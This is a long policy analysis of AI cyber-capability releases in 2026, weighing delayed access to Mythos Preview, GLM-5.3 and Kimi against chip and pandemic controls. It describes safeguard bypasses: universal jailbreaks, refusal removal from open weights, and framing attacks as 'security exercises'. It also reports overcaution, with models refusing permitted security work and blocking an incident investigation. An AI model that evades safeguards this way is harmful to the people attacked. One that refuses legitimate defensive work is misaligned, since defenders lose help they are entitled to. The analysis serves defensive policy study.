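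Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, while other partners waited longer. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after two weeks of work between the company and the government, according to Fortune (2026). It now had an extra classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers and deprived defenders of their best tool for at least two weeks.

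### How long the window lasted

The table gives several possible ends for the period in which defenders had an advantage.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview | April | A few weeks at most |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with hacking blocked | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beats Mythos 5 in a simulated network attack | By late July | Under 4 months |
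| The open-weight Kimi K3 completes the same attack at least once | July | Under 4 months |
| The open-weight GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 on the CyberGym benchmark | August | 4–5 months |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at developing exploits | Apparently not by early December | Almost 8 months so far |

The shortest estimate is misleading. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was much worse than the one partners received. Many of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

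On that trend, a typical leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network designed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with Mythos 5 second. At least one rival had therefore caught up by late July, several months earlier than Anthropic had predicted for the industry.

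A rival's closed model can still have safeguards, and its developer can ban users who try to attack others. But anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards and run it privately. When an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level therefore matters more to defenders than when a rival's closed model did, and the date depends on the stage of an attack.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for an Anthropic model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* identifies that model as Mythos 5, but Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, labels it Fable 5. Mythos 5 is more likely, since Fable 5 would have handed most of these tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8.

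But CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can crash a program after reading a description of the flaw. Epoch AI considered the benchmark nearly exhausted by June, so similar scores near the top are weak evidence that the models are equally capable. ExploitBench, a harder test, measures how far a model gets towards using known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run its own code. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On another exploit test, which allowed six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks and Mythos 5 solved 247. Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 was probably well behind Mythos Preview too.

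TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack at least once, which no model had managed before Mythos Preview, but on average it got only about halfway. An attacker who can make many attempts needs only one to succeed. On a harder set of challenges, though, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 made progress but solved none.

Broader indices give dates in between. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight lag in hacking at four to seven months, and described it as preparation time for defenders. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. Counted from 7 April, those lags would end between early August and early November. But AISI based its estimate on open-weight models that matched closed ones from November 2025 and February 2026,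 and warned that the estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump of April 2026. Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend, so an average lag is a poor guide to how long open-weight models would take to match it.

Chip controls cause only part of the observed lag. But if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April without effective safeguards, attackers could have started using it that day, so the whole wait for the next comparable model they could misuse counts as delay caused by withholding it. The delay is shorter if Anthropic would have spent some of those months on testing anyway, or if safeguards ready in April would have stopped most attackers.

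### What companies fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. The update does not give the total number of the 10,000 that the partners fixed, but it includes signs that repairs were speeding up. For example, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

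Public records show a similar rise. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations entered in a standard public register each month. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 monthly average, and in May it was 262% above that average.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs in a single version of Firefox, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third of them also with Mythos Preview, so the model found nearly three quarters of the bugs fixed that month.

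Mozilla could work this quickly because it had started before it got Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, earlier in the year, the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla then built its own system around public models. The model searches one file for a flaw, writes a test that should trigger it, and runs the test, which filters out most false alarms. Many copies do this in parallel. The system then removes duplicates and passes the rest to engineers, who judge how serious each bug is and write the fix. Once the system worked, replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview was easy.

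The rise from 22 bugs to 271 therefore reflects a better system and a wider search as well as a better model. It also took code from more than 100 people and, by Mozilla's account, long days over several months. One earlier change to Firefox's design also helped by closing off a whole route out of the browser's protective sandbox. Security researchers had used that route in the past, and the model repeatedly tried it and failed.

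### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Companies build much of their software on such projects, but volunteers maintain many of them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Totals for all severity levels can be compared over time. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the number of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated its dashboard on 2 November. The later figures also include flaws that other Claude models found.

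| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched reports doubled, but the backlog grew. Between the two dates, maintainers patched 532 flaws while Anthropic reported another 3,491. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws in the 4,458 reports still open in November. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken, some describe flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing, and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes.

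By November, most of the 37,966 possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Somebody first has to reproduce each one, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Anthropic hired six security firms to do this, and they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the reports the firms had checked. It had sent another 3,225 without that independent check, some of them because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

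Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, so sending reports faster would not have solved the problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Waiting is also risky, because other people may find the same flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

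Companies were faster largely because they could skip several of these steps. A company that finds a flaw in its own code doesn't have to persuade a stranger that it is real, can order its staff to fix it, and controls when the new version comes out. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool based on the public model Opus 4.7, businesses used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That was over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla has paid engineers and an established process for security fixes. The number of people available to fix flaws seems to have mattered more than whether the code was public.

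The last step is for users to install the patch. Until they do, they remain unprotected, and the patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. An open-weight model can therefore do harm well before it matches Mythos Preview, because it doesn't have to discover a flaw that a published fix reveals. If defenders use a delay to write patches faster but don't install them faster, they may increase this risk for a time.

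### Disputes over the model's lead and the data

The security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project a fantastic public relations move, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check. A reader replied that without those details Schneier could not know that the model was no better.

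Epoch AI's review supports part of Schneier's criticism. It found clear evidence of a large advance in developing exploits, but not in discovering vulnerabilities. Partners found many more flaws after they got Mythos Preview, but they were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools.

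There are good replies to the broader charge of exaggeration. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly. Epoch AI also found that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were dangerous, partly because it could prove a flaw was real by exploiting it. These improvements matter a great deal when checking reported flaws is the bottleneck.

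The open-source data are harder to defend. In early September Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in large batches, which may explain some of the difference. Few fixes had followed by either count, since both are less than 2% of the 26,153 possible flaws Anthropic had found by then.

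Claude's severity ratings are a bigger problem. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed by November, but that figure may overstate Claude's performance. It includes flaws that others had already reported, and since the firms reviewed the most serious-looking findings first, the rate may not hold for the more than 31,000 they had not reviewed.

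Some of Anthropic's secrecy is reasonable, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days or, if it is patched sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the details that does not reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic had recorded the finding when it published the hash and has not altered it since. Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw is serious.

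### Defenders left outside

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Project Glasswing a differential access programme, meaning one that gives trusted defenders a capability before others. Any such programme leaves out some people who would have used the capability well. Glasswing included only about 200 organisations even after its June expansion, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. The first group included few organisations from power, water and healthcare, although attacks on those sectors can endanger lives.

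Outsiders still benefited when partners repaired widely used software. A hospital gains from a safer Windows or Firefox as soon as it installs the update. But no partner was going to inspect the hospital's own programs or network setup. Fable 5 did not fill this gap in June, because its classifiers blocked searches for vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

The harm from this exclusion depends partly on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of public models, which is disputed. If public models were already good at finding flaws, as Epoch AI thinks, outsiders could have done much of the same work without Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's first months with Opus 4.6 suggest that a well-staffed organisation could. Outsiders would still have had more false alarms to sort through and more trouble telling which flaws an attacker could exploit. That extra work is harder for a small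 hospital or a volunteer than for a large software company, so the organisations with the fewest security staff probably lost the most by being left out.

On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access. By then GPT-5.6 Sol had matched Mythos 5 for more than two months, and GLM-5.3 was available with no such check on its users.

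## Delayed and reduced releases of open-weight models

A developer can restrict access to its own model for as long as it likes, but the restriction achieves little once someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable one. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three to seven months, depending on the skill and how it was measured. Developers can lengthen that lag by holding weights back or by removing dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI gained about six months by holding back GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 Z.ai gained two weeks and Moonshot perhaps two to four, which inconvenienced users little but gave defenders hardly any time to prepare.

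### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can screen requests, fix bypassed safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Z.ai acknowledged this before it published GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

The main safeguard that remains is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. The blogger jyn describes a version of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from Z.ai, that a group had altered to remove its refusals. The group reports that the altered model refused none of the requests in a standard test, which includes requests about cybercrime and biological weapons.

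Safeguards on closed models fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for all its users at once. The article also reports that in tests by another nonprofit, SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test.

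An access restriction can keep an ability from people who want to misuse it at most until an open-weight equivalent is released. It can stop being useful sooner if someone steals the weights or a rival offers the same ability through a poorly protected service. Anthropic could decide when to begin Project Glasswing but had no control over how long the project's head start would last.

### How far open-weight models trail

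Three groups have measured the lag between open-weight and closed models.

| Source | Ability measured | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
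| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

AISI's result for 2026 comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks in subjects such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. AISI considers 18 of the tasks suitable for someone with technical knowledge but little security experience, and eight to require the knowledge of an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

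AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep track of a long plan. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success in them does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, though a determined attacker would, so the true lag could be slightly shorter.

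Epoch AI's general estimate depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for chance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Its generous rule counted an open-weight model as caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model's central score to be higher would increase the average lag from four months to six.

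The average gap in scores was eight points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, closed models gain eight points in about seven months, which suggests that the stricter rule is more accurate. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its index excludes unreleased models.

The estimates of the lag in hacking ability agree more closely than they seem to. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI counted the lag up to October, seven weeks after Z.ai had published the weights. The lag on the day of publication was therefore about four and a half to five and a half months, well within AISI's range. Some scores on the index are based on only a few tests, so a difference of a month means little.

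Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. They also trailed by about seven months in Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, so no single number describes the lag. There is no clear trend either, since AISI's estimate of the hacking lag fell between 2025 and 2026 while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly. Raschka's figures for individual releases also vary. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

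Access restrictions can add to this lag by making distillation harder, but open-weight developers also have less compute and less money.

### From data centres to desktops

The first open-weight model with a given ability often needs expensive hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models in performance.

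GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*. An ordinary computer has much less. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was released soon after, and jyn estimates that a computer costing $5,000 to $15,000 can run it. Jyn expects it to be about as good at hacking as the full model or slightly worse, but had no test results.

The price of hardware probably adds little delay for attackers, because they can rent open-weight models by the hour from companies that host them. Owning the hardware mainly helps people who want privacy, whether for good or bad reasons.

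### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model wrote unusually coherent text for its time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI first released a version with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

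On 22 August, before OpenAI released its own model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published one of the same size and roughly the same quality. They had followed the method OpenAI described and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI therefore delayed public access to such a model by about six months, and gained little from withholding its own copy for the last two and a half months.

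OpenAI used the time for research on misuse. It gave the model to four university research groups, which studied, among other things, how persuasive readers found the model's writing and whether extremists could adapt it. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to rely on alone. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay probably prevented little harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be too weak to do much, but nobody could be sure of that in February.

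Two graduates could not reproduce a frontier model today, because training one now costs far more and developers keep their methods secret. But several large companies could, and some of them publish their models' weights.

### Z.ai's two-week hold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after further safety tests. The company had trained the model on security tasks, but the model's ability to exploit flaws grew more than the company had intended. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's score on ExploitBench was more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

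Z.ai used the two weeks to evaluate the model with selected security partners and strengthen its safeguards. It planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions on its own service to verified users. It also announced Open Source Shield, a programme to scan selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to its models. Much of the defensive work was already complete. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, two universities and several Chinese security companies had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects by the time of the launch.

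The weights came out on 28 August. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This condition may influence a large cloud company, but it does nothing to stop a criminal who downloads the model.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, either through Z.ai's service or through other companies that hosted the model. They had described the task as a security exercise,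 and an attacker could easily do the same.

Two weeks was also too short for much repair work, since open-source maintainers took about that long on average to patch a serious flaw. A short delay helps most when defenders already have patches ready to distribute.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of postponing the model's release. The removal lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, as The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

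Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points in the 14 weeks between the releases of K3 and K3.1 Pro. By a rough calculation, the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up amount to a little over two weeks of progress at that pace. This probably understates the effect, because points near the top of a scale are harder to gain. If progress is measured by the odds of success, as in CAISI's method, the filtering set the model back by about four weeks.

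K3.1 Pro's remaining ability to develop exploits is considerable. CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so Moonshot may have used the same test. If it did, K3.1 Pro's 81% would put it about level with Mythos 5, which scored 78% on ExploitBench. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so an open-weight model would have reached Mythos's level at developing exploits about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But developers can run the same test in different ways, so an outside comparison would be more convincing.

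Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training. To restore what Moonshot removed, someone would have to collect suitable material and train the model on it, whereas removing refusals only gives access to knowledge the model already has. That work would stop many less capable attackers, though a skilled and well-funded group could still do it.

Filtering also has no planned end, so it doesn't give defenders a set period in which to prepare. If Moonshot filters every model it trains, its models could stay weaker at hacking than they would otherwise be. But the public would get the full ability as soon as any other developer released an equally good unfiltered model.

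### Attacks built from published fixes

Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox exploited the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its delivery to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out.

The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack took less than two days, and the fastest took 12 hours.

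The cost of about $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including experiments and a realistic test environment. The attacks on the newest versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The fix should make similar attacks harder. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on Chrome without success, though a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

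Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are late to update. This protects them much less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker who needs two days still has most of the week left. Someone who installs updates a month late is exposed to every flaw revealed by about four weekly releases.

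Software developers can respond by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster. Ament and colleagues also advise against simultaneously publishing fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. Keeping all source code secret is not enough, because Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks after Anthropic gave it 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose code is not public. Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to become better at such work too, but have not tested them on it.

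Hospitals and power companies can't update their software every few days, because a faulty update could shut down equipment that people depend on. As jyn points out, some critical systems need a technician on site or a carefully staged installation. It makes more sense for these organisations to limit the damage from an attack by separating important equipment from the internet and restricting what each account can reach. This also takes time, which is an argument for using a delay to strengthen networks as well as to write patches.

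It is unclear how much harm open-weight models have done so far. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that publishing Mythos's weights in April would have caused more attacks but no disaster. The argument relied partly on how little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A later wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, known as Black October, made Lambert less confident in the argument but did not lead Lambert to abandon it.

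The quiet first month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time the model came out, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to repair software, and GLM-5.3 was much worse than Mythos 5 at developing exploits. The October disclosures are also ambiguous, because defenders find more flaws when they search harder.

### What delay costs the users of open weights

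AISI lists several benefits that people lose while a developer holds back a model's weights. Users of an open-weight model can run it on their own computers without sending confidential data to anyone. They can adapt it to a particular task, and its developer can't change it or take it away. Foreign customers who depended on Fable 5 in June lost access for almost three weeks, but an American order could not have switched off a model they already had on their own machines.

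Open-weight models are also often much cheaper. AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5, the figures were $0.28 and $12.50. Some research, including part of AISI's own safety research, also requires direct access to the weights.

Open-weight models also help defenders. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American models had stopped those models from helping. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because criminals can change their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

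During a short hold, users lose only the improvement over the best open-weight model they already have. During Z.ai's two-week hold, people could keep using GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so the loss was small. Users would lose much more under a permanent ban on publishing models above some level of ability, and the loss would grow as closed models improved. With filtering, users of K3.1 Pro permanently lose some help with testing programs for weaknesses, because defenders need the same knowledge for testing that attackers use to break in.

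### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government may soon have more influence over when these models appear. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Models whose weights people can already download would therefore be unaffected. New open-source exports of a listed technology would need a licence, but the procedure would be simplified. The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

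Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the interim requirement has not stopped major releases.

Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3. Under a licensing system, the government could impose a similar wait or refuse permission to release a model. The draft rules do not restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so a strict version could push developers to sell access instead of publishing weights. Foreign users might keep the low prices but would lose much of the privacy and independence of running the models themselves.

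The effect on the worldwide lag also depends on developers elsewhere. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had published nothing comparable, the worldwide lag would have been about three months longer. A licensing procedure that only delayed each release by a few weeks would lengthen the lag by no more than a few weeks.

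## Conditions under which delay was worth its cost

Controls on diseases, chips and AI models have caused delays of between a few days and about three years. Longer delays were not always more useful, because people finished far more protective work during some delays than others.

| Case | Time bought | What was ready by the end | What it cost | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel bans against COVID-19 and its variants | Days to a few weeks | More booster doses in England; few working tests in the United States | Lost travel; a penalty for countries that report variants | The virus spread widely within weeks |
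| Closed borders in Australia and New Zealand | Nearly two years | Vaccines for more than 90% of adults | Divided families, lost tourism and migration, public debt | Most people caught the virus after vaccination, and fewer died than in most similar countries |
| American controls on AI chips | Probably one to three months | More compute than China, but no agreed use for the time | Lost sales; Chinese limits on rare earths | Chinese models were about four to eight months behind in 2026 |
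| Controls on chipmaking machines and memory | Perhaps three years | More compute than China, but no agreed use for the time | Faster Chinese investment in substitutes | Chinese factories remain at least a generation behind |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | A few weeks to almost eight months | Many repairs to company software, few to open-source software | Hospitals and other outsiders lacked the best tool | Rivals caught up while most reported open-source flaws had no known fix |
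| Staged release of GPT-2 | About six months | Early research on misuse; an imperfect detector | Little | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| Hold on the weights of GLM-5.3 | Two weeks | Some safety tests | Little | Researchers easily bypassed the model's safeguards |

The rows measure different things. For example, the delay for chipmaking machines and memory is in how many AI chips Huawei can make, while the delay for AI chips is in what Chinese models can do.

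### A rule for weighing a delay

The following rule is an original simplification and does not come from the literature. A delay of D months pays when the harm that preparation removes, plus the harm that later arrival avoids, exceeds the running cost plus the lasting cost:

(p + a)·D > r·D + L

Here p is the harm that each month of preparation removes, a is the harm that each month of later arrival avoids, and r is the harm and expense of keeping the control in place for a month. L is the lasting harm, such as that from a rival's new industry or a government's reluctance to report the next outbreak. All four must be in the same unit, such as deaths or dollars.

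Suppose that preparation removes 10 units of harm a month (p) and later arrival avoids 1 a month (a), while the control costs 4 a month (r) and has a lasting cost of 20 (L). A six-month delay then has a benefit of 66 and a cost of 44, so it is worth its cost. The break-even point is L/(p + a − r), or 20/7, so a delay of less than about three months is not. If preparation removes only 2 units a month, a six-month delay has a benefit of 18 at the same cost of 44. A longer delay would make this worse, because each month adds 3 units of benefit and 4 of cost.

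Extending a control is a different decision from imposing one, because by then the lasting harm has usually already occurred. Another month is worthwhile if p + a is greater than r. If preparation in the first example slowed to 2 units a month after month six, a seventh month would do more harm than good, even though the first six were well worth it. Similarly, the Australian and New Zealand inquiries concluded that their governments were right to buy time but slow to change course.

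Preparation often removes no harm until a remedy is ready. Suppose a remedy takes 12 months to develop and then removes 100 units of harm, with the other values as before. Ending the control after 11 months brings a benefit of 11 at a cost of 64, but ending it after 12 months brings a benefit of 112 at a cost of 68. If the remedy might fail, a government that commits to the full 12 months needs at least a 56% chance of success to break even. Ending the control just before a remedy is ready and waiting for a remedy that fails are therefore among the worst outcomes.

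A control should be credited only with preparation that would not have happened without it. If a follower is seven months behind and a control caused two of those months, defenders would have had the other five anyway. Adding everyone's gains and losses together also hides who gains and who loses. The Omicron travel bans gave England time to administer some extra booster doses, but much of the harm fell on southern Africa.

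Six conditions might make a delay worth its cost. Acting early and leaving few ways around the control lengthen D. A foreseeable remedy, funded preparation, and access for those who must prepare raise p. A plan for ending the control keeps people from bearing r after p has fallen.

### Early action and few ways around

Early action helped in most cases, but the result depended on how far the disease or capability had already spread. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders while they could still trace most infections. England restricted travel within days of hearing about Omicron, but most of the variant's largest chains of transmission there had already begun. The United States gave four weeks' notice of its December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese buyers used that time to stockpile the memory.

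Canada suspended flights from India early, while Delta was still rare in Canada. The American travel restriction of February 2020 came early enough to gain a few days, but the country wasted most of them because its tests did not work.

Toner told 80,000 Hours, an interview podcast, that how well a control works depends on what the buyer will do instead. A country that can't buy light bulbs from one seller will buy them from another. Controls work much better on products with very few suppliers that newcomers can't easily replace, such as ASML's EUV machines and the software that engineers use to design chips, which comes mainly from American companies. Toner therefore finds the case for equipment controls more straightforward than the case for chip controls, but thinks the United States has paid more attention to chips and has not enforced the equipment controls very rigorously.

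Chip controls have caused some delay even though Chinese companies found several ways around them. The controls can still work despite leaks because each smuggled chip adds only a little compute. Restricting access to a model fails if its weights are stolen even once, since a single copy contains the whole capability. Even perfect security would not have kept Mythos Preview's lead for long, because rivals were building similar models themselves.

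### A remedy and the people to prepare it

Australia and New Zealand's clearest advantage was a remedy with a foreseeable date, but they had this only from late 2020. Until then, keeping the borders closed was a gamble. American Samoa did well in 1918–20 without a remedy because the influenza that eventually arrived killed nobody there, which officials could not have counted on. A government can reasonably delay a threat without a remedy in sight if waiting has few drawbacks or the threat would do enormous harm, but it should then treat the search for a remedy as part of the policy.

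Defenders who used Mythos Preview didn't have to invent a remedy, because programmers already know how to fix most flaws once they understand them. The defenders could predict how long one repair would take, but not how many flaws the model would find.

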